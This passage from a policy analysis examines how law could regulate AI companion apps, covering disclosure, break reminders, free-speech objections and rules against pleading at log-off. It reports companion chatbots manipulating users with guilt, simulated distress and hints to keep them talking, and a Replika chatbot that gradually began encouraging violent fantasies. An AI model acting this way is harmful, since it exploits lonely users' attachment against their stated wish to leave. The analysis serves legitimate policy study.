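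Disclosure prevents the worst deceptions, such as a chatbot giving Mr Wongbandue an address and insisting it was a real person, but it does much less about attachment. Participants in the farewell experiments knew they were talking to an AI companion, and the pleading still kept them in the conversation. Similarly, Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI and found that labelling the messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

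However, labelling a reply as AI-written can reduce the comfort people get from it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Reminding users that a companion is AI might therefore reduce its benefit without making it easier to leave.

The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that repeatedly reminding users that a companion isn't human could do harm. Many users already know it isn't human, and some confide in it for that reason. The reminders could deepen an isolated person's distress, which is most dangerous if that person is already thinking about suicide. The argument is based on related research, not on a trial of the reminders themselves, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. This is a good reason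 to test the wording before requiring every firm to use it.

Evidence on break reminders comes mainly from other products, and the effects are small. Internal TikTok documents revealed in Kentucky's lawsuit show that a time-limit prompt cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Auer and Griffiths studied pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. A simple message led 0.67% of players to stop, compared with 1.39% for a fuller message that told players how unusual their behaviour was and corrected common mistaken beliefs.

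Better wording doubled the effect, but more than 98% of players still kept playing. A reminder in a companion app may work better, because a chat has no jackpot, or worse, because the character may be asking the user to stay. No published trial appears to have tested the three-hour reminders that New York and California require. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but not whether users took a break.

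## Would stronger duties wrong adult users or restrict speech?

Users can ignore a reminder after three hours without losing anything, but they could lose a good deal under a duty to prevent dependence, because a firm might comply by making its companions colder or turning lonely customers away. Parts of that duty might also be unconstitutional in the United States.

### Paternalism and the insult of a label

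Some adults know they are talking to an AI and are glad they found it. In an account in Longreads, a Norwegian woman in her fifties credited her Replika with helping her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* quotes two survivors of sexual abuse. One said that when her companion asked for her opinion, it felt like "finally getting my voice". The other left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the app and called herself "happily retired from human relationships".

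A regulator looking for signs of dependence might well flag the second woman, although she describes an escape from a lifetime of toxic relationships. She may be wrong, but adults are free to be wrong about their love lives, and consumer agencies don't review whom they date.

Disabled people have long experience of protection that turns into control. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, argued that shielding them from every risk denied them dignity. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people equal legal capacity, and the committee that monitors it tells governments to respect people's own "will and preferences" instead of deciding what is best for them. The UCPD's wording fits poorly with that standard because it lists "mental infirmity" alongside "credulity", which suggests that a condition such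 as depression is a kind of gullibility.

A court that finds the widower vulnerable only expects less resistance from him when it judges the firm's conduct. He keeps his right to subscribe, spend and talk for as long as he likes. He might still resent hearing a judge call his grief an infirmity, and the DFA's term, "circumstance", would be more polite.

More importantly, a rule can restrain the firm without restraining the user. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished overriding a person's free choice from preventing something the person has not really chosen. When the widower says goodnight, he has made a choice, and a rule against pleading with him to stay would protect that choice. In the experiments, most people who kept talking after a manipulative farewell had repeated that they wanted to go. Perske's argument also depends on people knowing what risk they are taking, but the widower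 does not know that the firm measured how long the pleading keeps him.

The objection does succeed against rules that limit companionship itself. Teo and colleagues point out that people can exercise their autonomy through these products, by seeking connection and working out who they are. A cap on an adult's hours, or on how affectionate a character may be, would interfere with that. Some people may enjoy a clingy character, much as others choose sad films, and a rule could let them switch one on. Brown (2025) reports that OpenAI has already announced an adults-only option, erotica in ChatGPT for "verified adults".

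### When firms cut users off

Lonely and distressed people are an AI companion firm's riskiest customers, but they may also be the ones who gain most. Excluding them may be the cheapest way to avoid liability. The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for several things, including harm caused by a protective measure. Replika's users would recognise this kind of harm.

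#### Replika in 2023

The Italian order of 3 February 2023 gave Replika's maker, Luka, 20 days to comply. Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide and, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, issued no statement to prepare users for the change. Chatbots that had returned users' advances now told users to change the subject.

Reuters' *Limits on erotic roleplay sparks backlash among AI chat app users* (2023) described Andrew McCarroll, a 38-year-old in Montana who had started using Replika while caring for his wife, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. She supported his relationship with his Replika character, whom he had "married" in the app. He knew the software was not sentient. After the update he felt lonelier and said it was "like losing a relationship".

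*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Total posting also rose, but the negative share grew by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The figures rely on software to classify the posts, and they don't show how the average user felt, because people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most customers.

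The team also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. On a 100-point scale, they rated how much they would mourn each loss at 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but the companion stood out for the grief they expected to feel. These were predictions about an imagined loss.

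On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. De Freitas and colleagues treat the earlier removal as a response to the Italian order, but Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the order had nothing to do with it. A former head of AI at the company said it had previously emphasized sexual content to increase subscriptions, which Kuyda denied. If that account is right, the firm made money from users' attachment to their companions and later disrupted it.

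#### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for things such as work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" snatching away a child's plate. Of the posts that called the change forced or imposed, 52% demanded rights or a say, compared with 15% of the others, but only 31 posts described the change that way. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief when they are campaigning in public.

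*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a comparison of the two events, in which Replika's users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner reacted more negatively.

The GPT-4o episode weakens the claim that legal duties cause users to lose their companions. OpenAI removed the model as part of a product launch, and no regulator had asked it to. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, which followed a year of lawsuits, supports the claim better. Both kinds of withdrawal hurt people, so a law that penalised firms for keeping users attached but did not regulate how firms cut users off would add to the harm.

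### Should a duty cover how companions change and end?

The law should also cover how a firm ends a character, if the aim is to protect people from the firm's power over something they love. The firm controls whether the character exists as well as what it says, and a sudden ending can do more harm than an extra half hour of conversation.

There is some evidence about which endings to AI companion relationships go better. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) searched more than 300,000 Reddit posts and closely read about 800. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Those who thought a change might be reversible often got stuck repeatedly trying to repair their companion, and one described this as an addiction. The researchers found no major platform that had designed a proper ending.

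Their finding complicates the remedy of letting users return to the earlier version. Replika's users got their companions back, but only after seven weeks of not knowing whether they would. A firm should therefore tell users early whether a change is final.

A duty on endings might require the firm to tell the widower the date and explain plainly what will change, and to give him a copy of his conversations. The copy may not console him. One of the GPT-4o protesters wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and Lai argues that people who see a companion this way cannot simply move it to another service. The duty would also have to stop the firm from using the ending to make a sale, since "upgrade or lose her" is a harsher version of the memory charge.

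No firm can run every old model forever, and some models should be withdrawn quickly. Several of the lawsuits over deaths and delusions concern GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its withdrawal. Popular protest is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. A notice period would need an exception for urgent risks.

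The duty to give notice would also need a threshold. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 22% of the discussions about models were about personalities that had drifted without a version change. A firm can give notice of a new model, a removed feature or a shutdown, but not of a change it did not plan.

### Is a companion's conversation protected speech?

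The objection that stronger duties would restrict speech is mainly American, because the US First Amendment prevents federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. European courts also protect expression, but they accept proportionate limits more readily, especially on commercial messages.

The free-speech objection rests on strong precedent. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that games get full First Amendment protection. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must usually show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. A state could hardly ban a scene in which a game character begs the player to stay just because players find it moving.

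#### What the Garcia ruling decided

Character Technologies relied on this tradition when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit. Judge Anne Conway declined on 21 May 2025 because she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

The decision was narrower than many headlines suggested. Conway also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. She limited the product claims to the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* notes. She left the main question open, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling because the case settled.

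Free speech groups thought the judge had made a serious mistake. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) called her analysis "cursory" and warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) of profound implications for free speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong, because a chatbot communicates with people in words.

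Others deny that the output is speech at all. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) argues that a language model strings words together by probability, with no intention to communicate. That seems too strong, because it would let a state forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Corbin Barthold of the technology trade group NetChoice argued at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) that speech rights belong first to the listener, who may read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights.

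Barthold went further and said that deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be is an expressive choice by its developer. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said on the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive, but much of it is not. Her position better fits the Supreme Court's latest major ruling, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which protected platforms' editorial choices about what to show but left open the question of feeds that respond only to how users behave. The widower's firm kept the pleading because it lengthened sessions, which looks much more like the case the Court left open than like an editorial choice.

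#### Later rulings

As of July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review found no definitive guidance from the courts. OpenAI has since asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

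Court decisions about social media offer hints but settle little for AI companions, because a feed arranges other people's posts while a companion generates its own text. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law on addictive feeds for minors, but blocked a rule about displaying "like" counts, which it considered a restriction on content. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account of the decision, summarizes it as protecting a firm's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it.

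#### Content, design and commercial conduct

A rule is safer from a free-speech challenge the less it depends on what the character says. A rule on the memory charge is the easiest to defend, because the price of a plan is commercial conduct, not a message. Rules on notifications are also fairly easy to defend. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them any more mail. By analogy, a state could let the widower stop the "I miss you" messages for good.

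A ban on pleading is harder to defend. Washington's law forbids AI companions to simulate distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave. An official has to read the message to know whether it breaks the rule, so the rule looks like a restriction on content, and *Brown* shows that such a law can fail even if it is meant to protect children. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that proposes a transaction, which "please don't leave" does not do. This weakens the argument the state could make that pleading is a technique for retaining customers. A rule that a conversation must end when the user says goodbye would be easier to defend, because it would apply regardless of what the companion's next message said.

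Constant agreement is the hardest to regulate, since a rule against it would have officials deciding when a chatbot ought to contradict someone.

Requirements to disclose plain facts, such as a price or a closing date, carry less risk. Requirements to disclose a system's purposes can raise more problems. In its criticism of the FTC's proposed statement, Techdirt gives the example of Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that declares its religious outlook and also promises to tell users the truth. The FTC might find the disclosure inadequate because the promise seems to contradict it, and the agency would then be judging theology. Requiring a firm to disclose that it measures how long its character keeps people talking would not raise this problem.

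### Can a firm comply with a ban on "dependence"?

The KIDS Act would ban designs "likely to create emotional dependencies", but engineers have no way to measure that likelihood, and the same character may comfort one person and make another dependent. Teo and colleagues suggest that the benefits and harms of human-likeness both grow with its degree, so there may be no natural place to set a limit. A firm that faces a large fine and can't tell what the law allows will be overly cautious and make its product colder for users.

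Defenders of broad rules can reply that fairness law has always relied on general standards. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it deliberately declined to list unfair practices. The conference report explained, "There is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." The UCPD has a general clause for the same reason. Negligence law likewise requires reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends on the facts of each case.

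American courts have tested this argument in data security cases. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel group that had been hacked three times complained that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. The appeals court held that the group was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, and that it had received that notice. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. Regulators can therefore rely on a broad standard to establish that a firm broke the law, but their orders must specify what the firm has to do.

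The comparison is imperfect because a hotel can check its own passwords and firewalls, while a firm can only partly observe whether a customer is dependent. The reply therefore works much better for a duty to take reasonable care than for a flat ban on causing dependence. A firm can know whether it ran tests, whether people stayed after saying goodbye, and what it did when customers repeatedly failed to cancel. The widower's firm had measured the result itself, so it could not plausibly blame a vague law for failing to notice it.

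Broad standards are also fairer when the first sanction is mild. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a firm that misjudges what the standard requires usually only has to stop the practice, whereas the DFA would allow fines of up to 6% of turnover from the start. With penalties that large, firms can reasonably ask for published guidance and examples before enforcement begins.

In the United States, courts demand more precision from laws that touch speech, even those that serve a good cause, so vagueness and free speech objections reinforce each other. In a post for Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) describes xAI's July 2026 challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Masnick condemns such tools but still considers the law badly overbroad.

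### What better drafting cannot fix

Paternalism and vagueness are mainly objections to particular rules. The speech objection also depends on the rule, but redrafting cannot remove it from a rule about what an AI character may say.

| Possible rule | Does it override the user's choice? | Can a firm tell whether it complies? | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surcharge for memory the customer has already built up | No | Yes | Low |
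| No notifications after a user asks them to stop | No | Yes | Low |
| Notice before a major change or shutdown | No | Yes, if the law defines "major" | Low |
| Conversation ends at the first goodbye | Rarely | Mostly, though software may misread a goodbye | Moderate |
| No simulated distress when a user leaves | Only for users who want it | Mostly | High |
| No excessive agreement | Sometimes | No | High |
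| Daily time limit for adults | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| No design that causes dependence | Often, if firms respond by making characters colder | No, unless the law says what to test | High where it reaches the character's words |

The concern that firms will cut off attached customers counts somewhat against any duty, because every duty makes those customers more expensive to serve. Legislators can reduce this effect by requiring notice and by not holding firms liable for warmth alone. But they cannot make a company stay in business, and small companion-app makers, which have the least money for testing and legal advice, are the most likely to leave the market. If the widower's app closed for that reason, he would be free of the pleading but would also lose the character.

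## Where would new rules be needed, and what could they say?

The widower's claims are stronger under some laws than others. In this table, "reached" means an authority would have a strong claim on the facts of his case, and "not reached" means it would have a weak claim or none.

| Law | Memory moved to a dearer plan | Pleading at log-off | "I miss you" notifications | Constant warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
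| EU: UCPD | Reached | Arguable | Arguable | Not reached |
| EU: AI Act bans | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| EU: DFA, as proposed | Reached | Reached | Arguable | Not reached |
| EU: KIDS Act, as proposed (minors only) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Britain: DMCC Act | Reached | Arguable | Arguable | Not reached |
| Britain: Online Safety Act | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
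| Australia: unconscionable conduct | Arguable | Arguable | Not reached | Not reached |
| Australia: section 28B, from July 2027 | Arguable | Reached | Arguable | Not reached |
| US: section 5 of the FTC Act | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Not reached |
| US: state consumer protection statutes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Not reached |
| US: state companion laws | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
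| China: interim measures | Not reached | Reached, if begging obstructs his exit | Arguable | Not reached |

Existing consumer law deals best with the memory charge, because it costs him money. Only two laws and one proposal, all from 2026, clearly cover a character that begs him to stay, and only China's law is in force. An adult in Europe, Britain or the United States therefore has no clear protection against such pleading today.

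No law restricts constant warmth in AI products. That is probably right, because a few weeks of evidence would not justify banning something customers pay for. The stronger arguments for new rules are that attachment can lead to harm and that this harm is difficult to prove.

### Adults harmed without a purchase

Most consumer law protects decisions about money, so it offers little to someone who loses only time. The DFA would narrow this gap by treating continued use of a service as a transactional decision, but distress alone would still not be enough to trigger protection.

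The campaign group European Digital Rights proposes a broader change, a new regulation on "structural fairness" (EDRi, 2026). It argues that the EU's main digital laws impose no "general duty to design services that respect fairness and autonomy". Such a duty could apply even without a purchase. But a court would have to decide what respecting autonomy means for a product whose users want to become attached to it, and firms would have little guidance until then.

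Sciences Po and BEUC propose a narrower change to the AI Act. They want psychological harm to count without a link to physical injury, and suggest drawing on the World Health Organization's definitions of mental health. A clinical standard would help someone who became depressed or could not stop using an app, but it would do little for the widower, who may be well apart from spending three hours a day in conversations he tries to leave.

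They also want people to be able to claim compensation for psychological harm without proving fault. They think the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves such harm out. That describes the old directive better than its 2024 replacement, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software and medically recognised damage to psychological health. The new directive still doesn't cover distress that no doctor would diagnose, and a right to sue over such distress would be hard to limit.

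### Harm that builds up over many messages

An authority that reads only one evening's chat may miss a problem that develops over weeks. Testers for Sciences Po and BEUC played an invented user on Replika for several weeks. When the user described violent fantasies, such as a kidnapping, the chatbot at first tried to dissuade him. Over time it raised fewer concerns, and eventually it made suggestions of its own. The testers tried only one invented user on each app, so this may not be typical.

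*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, proposes an independent body to rate AI companions. The body would be modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. It would test for guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes, excessive agreement and safeguards that weaken during long sessions. Goutbeek cites research in which cars with five stars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than cars with two. Rover stopped making its 100 model after a one-star rating destroyed demand for it.

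Cars are easier to rate than chatbots, though. A crash test is over in a moment and gives much the same result each time, whereas a chatbot's answers vary, its maker can change the model overnight, and the harm may take months to appear. Euro NCAP also had help from fleet managers and insurers, who paid attention to its ratings. Nobody insures the widower against harm from his AI companion, and a warning that a character is clingy may attract people who want an affectionate one.

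Mandatory testing would not depend on customers reading ratings. Sciences Po and BEUC suggest compulsory audits, the option of outside oversight and a possible power to suspend harmful functions. If lawmakers required tests before release, software could simulate a user over hundreds of evenings and show whether the character becomes more possessive. But a simulated user cannot become lonely, so measuring loneliness takes real people and time. The Oxford trial of warm and cold chatbots needed about 2,000 adults for four weeks, and few small companion firms could afford a trial like that.

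### Dependence that the product created

Goutbeek would impose a duty of care on firms to protect people before they become dependent. The duty would be based on how people use a system, whatever its maker says it is for. That makes sense because many people start using a chatbot for ordinary tasks and only later confide in it. Firms would have to involve clinical experts in the design, monitor outcomes and refer people to professional help when appropriate, and they could not use guilt to keep people talking.

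Firms that did not want these obligations would have to actively discourage health-related use. The proposal's main weakness is that some firms would turn distressed users away. Goutbeek would also ban systems that present themselves as in love with the user, though some adults buy a companion for that purpose.

#### A limit on advertising

Goutbeek also wants to reduce the financial incentive to create dependence, which he thinks is strongest when advertising pays for the chatbot. He would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To show advertisements, a provider would have to demonstrate that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. If that proved politically impossible, he would settle for banning paid influence inside the chatbot's answers. He wrote in April 2026 that no major provider was yet selling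 such influence, so few companies had a reason to fight a ban.

The obvious drawback is the loss of free access. Goutbeek replies that tools with real medical benefits should go through approval as medical devices, and that losing free access to tools that do not work is no special injustice. But this leaves out companions that can ease loneliness without treating an illness.

The limit would also miss the widower, who pays a subscription, even though subscription firms can profit from attachment too. Sciences Po and BEUC found that Replika increasingly urged their tester to buy its Pro plan at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement.

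#### A duty of loyalty

The American privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would address this incentive. It would bar firms from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The firm in the widower's case could not then defend the pleading by saying it helped the business.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal in 2019, arguing that a firm whose income depends on capturing people's attention cannot be loyal both to them and to its shareholders. The widower's best interests are also hard to determine. He might be better off talking less or having company every evening, and he has a stronger claim than a court to decide which.

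#### Public Citizen's model law

The model state law in Claypool's report for Public Citizen uses similar language about a "trusting party's best interests", but applies it only to the collection and storage of information. Its main rule would keep chatbots with "human-like" features away from minors. These features include prompting the user to return for companionship and offering "increased intimacy based on engagement or pay", which nearly describes the memory charge.

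An attorney general could seek $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. Minors and their parents could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for their actual losses if higher. The law includes advice to legislators to phase the rules in, because children who rely on a companion could be at risk if they lost it suddenly.

The model law's definition of "human-like" covers any chatbot that suggests it has emotions, so general chatbots might have to check ages or offer minors a plainer version. Claypool calls further measures for vulnerable adults "essential", but the model law does much more for minors. It gives adults such as the widower little beyond the data rule and a duty to respond to emergencies.

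### Behaviour that nobody chose

A firm may argue that it never told its AI character to plead with users. Lack of intent is generally no defence in EU and British consumer law, but the argument is stronger under the AI Act's ban on purposeful manipulation. Goutbeek thinks an authority would have to prove intent, which is difficult when a behaviour emerges from training. Sciences Po and BEUC disagree. Lawmakers could settle the matter by stating in the Act that a developer's intention is irrelevant.

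Product liability is another way to deal with unplanned behaviour. *Addictive by Design* (Steigman, 2026) summarises a proposal by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to apply it to AI companions. Courts could hold a firm responsible for a defective design, such as a feature that encourages addiction, or for failing to warn users about emotional harm. A car maker can be liable for brakes that fail even though it meant them to work, and by the same reasoning a firm could be liable for a character that pleads with users even though nobody intended it to.

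Many American courts also ask whether a safer design was available. Flourish, the wellness app in the farewell audit, would be an example.

Gordon-Tapiero sees lawsuits as a form of regulation because they can set safety standards and uncover information that legislators can use later. This can fail when cases end in confidential settlements, as the Character.AI cases did. A claimant must also have suffered an injury. Someone whose AI companion made them seriously ill might have a case, but the widower has lost only time and money. Product liability would therefore help when unplanned behaviour injures people, but not when it only keeps them talking.

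### Evidence that only the firm holds

An authority may not know that a firm's test results exist, and shifting the burden of proof would make the authority less dependent on them. BEUC's report with Sciences Po lists such a shift, for online manipulation cases, among the possible contents of the Digital Fairness Act (DFA).

Such a rule could require an authority to first show, through test conversations, that a character regularly pleads with people who say goodbye. The firm would then have to prove that the pleading does not affect what those people do. The firm in the widower's case would lose, because its own tests show that the pleading does affect what people do.

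The rule would be harsher on a small firm that had never tested anything and would have to prove a negative. Courts may also hesitate to impose a fine of up to 6% of turnover based on a presumption. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to orders to stop a practice. Another option is to copy the EU's new product liability rules, under which a court presumes that a product is defective if the firm refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence.

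Outside researchers can supply some of the missing evidence. The farewell audit, for example, needed no cooperation from the firms. But a provider can change its terms or block testers, so Goutbeek wants the DFA to stop providers of AI used for emotional purposes from obstructing independent safety tests.

He also wants to remove an obstacle in medical device law. Researchers who study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to treat it as a medical device and get the required approvals, even though the same patients can use it freely at home.

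Researchers using test accounts can see what a character says, but not what the firm knew or how real users fared. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to internal data, but only from very large platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, and Goutbeek wrote in April 2026 that the Commission was considering whether to bring it under those rules. If it did, the rules would cover searches but not the conversations in which people confide.

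A wider right of access should start with the results of firms' experiments, because users' conversations are too private to share freely. Sciences Po and BEUC also propose protecting whistleblowers throughout AI development and requiring firms to report large-scale psychological manipulation. Whistleblower protection may be the cheapest remedy, and it would cover whoever ran the test at the firm in the widower's case, who could tell a regulator about it.

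### Intimate conversations in a company sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that private conversations can become an asset for creditors. According to Sciences Po and BEUC, the company asks users in its privacy policy not to include sensitive personal information in chats. This advice is unrealistic for people who use a companion to talk about their lives, and it shifts the risk onto them.

Public Citizen's model law would leave firms with less information to sell, because they could keep only the minimum they need for a legitimate purpose. But the widower wants his character to remember his wife, so the firm needs to keep his conversations about her. The model law does not specifically address what should happen to those conversations when the company changes owners.

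Goutbeek proposes data portability and plans for when a companion is shut down. These would let the widower take his history to another service, but would not by themselves delete the copy a buyer acquires. A rule on sales could let the buyer use old conversations only to continue the service, and require it to delete those of anyone who does not agree to the transfer. Creditors would probably recover less, and some companions might go unsold.

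### Three ways to write a rule on pleading

Researchers have measured how often companion apps plead and how users respond, which makes it possible to compare rules. Lawmakers could ban pleading specifically, ban manipulation in general, or make firms responsible for the effect of their characters' replies.

| | Blacklist entry | Broad standard | Outcome duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible wording | "A chatbot must not answer a goodbye with simulated distress, guilt or restraint." | "A firm must not operate a chatbot in a way likely to manipulate its users." | "A firm must ensure that its chatbot's replies do not keep people talking after they choose to leave." |
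| What it catches | "I need you" and similar pleas, whatever their effect | Any tactic that an authority can show to be manipulative | Any reply that measurably delays people, planned or not |
| What it misses | Subtler hooks and new tactics | Cases that no authority has the time or evidence to bring | Harm to a few people that disappears in an average |
| Cost to enforce | Low, since transcripts are enough | High, because of expert evidence and appeals | High to set up, then moderate |

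The blacklist entry would be the cheapest to enforce, because an authority could regularly repeat the farewell audit, which needed only 1,200 short conversations. Domínguez de Olazábal favours outright bans because complex legal assessments have not stopped deceptive designs from spreading, even where the law already forbids them. In its 2024 review of consumer law, which Goutbeek cites, the Commission estimated that illegal online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year.

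But the entry would stop the crudest lines and still allow the most effective one, a hint that there is more to say. The hint would be allowed because it contains no guilt or distress, and firms would soon learn to use it.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects questions about the limits of the Commission's proposed power to add new entries, since EU legislators may delegate only non-essential parts of a law.

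A broad standard, such as the DFA's general ban on manipulative interfaces, could also cover the hint. But an authority would have to prove that the hint manipulates people, and the first case might take years. The firm would argue that the hint is just a cliffhanger, which television writers have used for decades. In response, the authority could point to the participants who kept saying they wanted to go.

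Under an outcome duty, the firm would randomly give some users a neutral goodbye and compare how long they stayed with how long other users stayed. A limit of ten extra seconds would have ruled out all five manipulative lines in the published experiment, including the hint, without anyone classifying the words or finding out who had planned them.

An average can still hide effects on the people who matter most. If one user in a thousand stayed an extra hour and the rest were unaffected, the average would rise by less than four seconds. The firm would therefore have to report results for its heaviest users separately. The regulator would also need staff who could tell when a firm had defined "goodbye" in its own favor. Small firms may not have enough users for a reliable comparison.

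In the United States, the outcome duty, like the blacklist entry, could face a First Amendment challenge. The duty depends on how people respond to the character's words, and the Supreme Court has generally treated rules based on listeners' reactions as restrictions on content.

Lawmakers could combine these forms. They could blacklist the obvious pleas for every firm, require large providers to measure and report outcomes, and use the general standard against tactics that the other two rules miss. The widower's firm might be too small for the reporting requirement, but the blacklist would still cover its character's plea.
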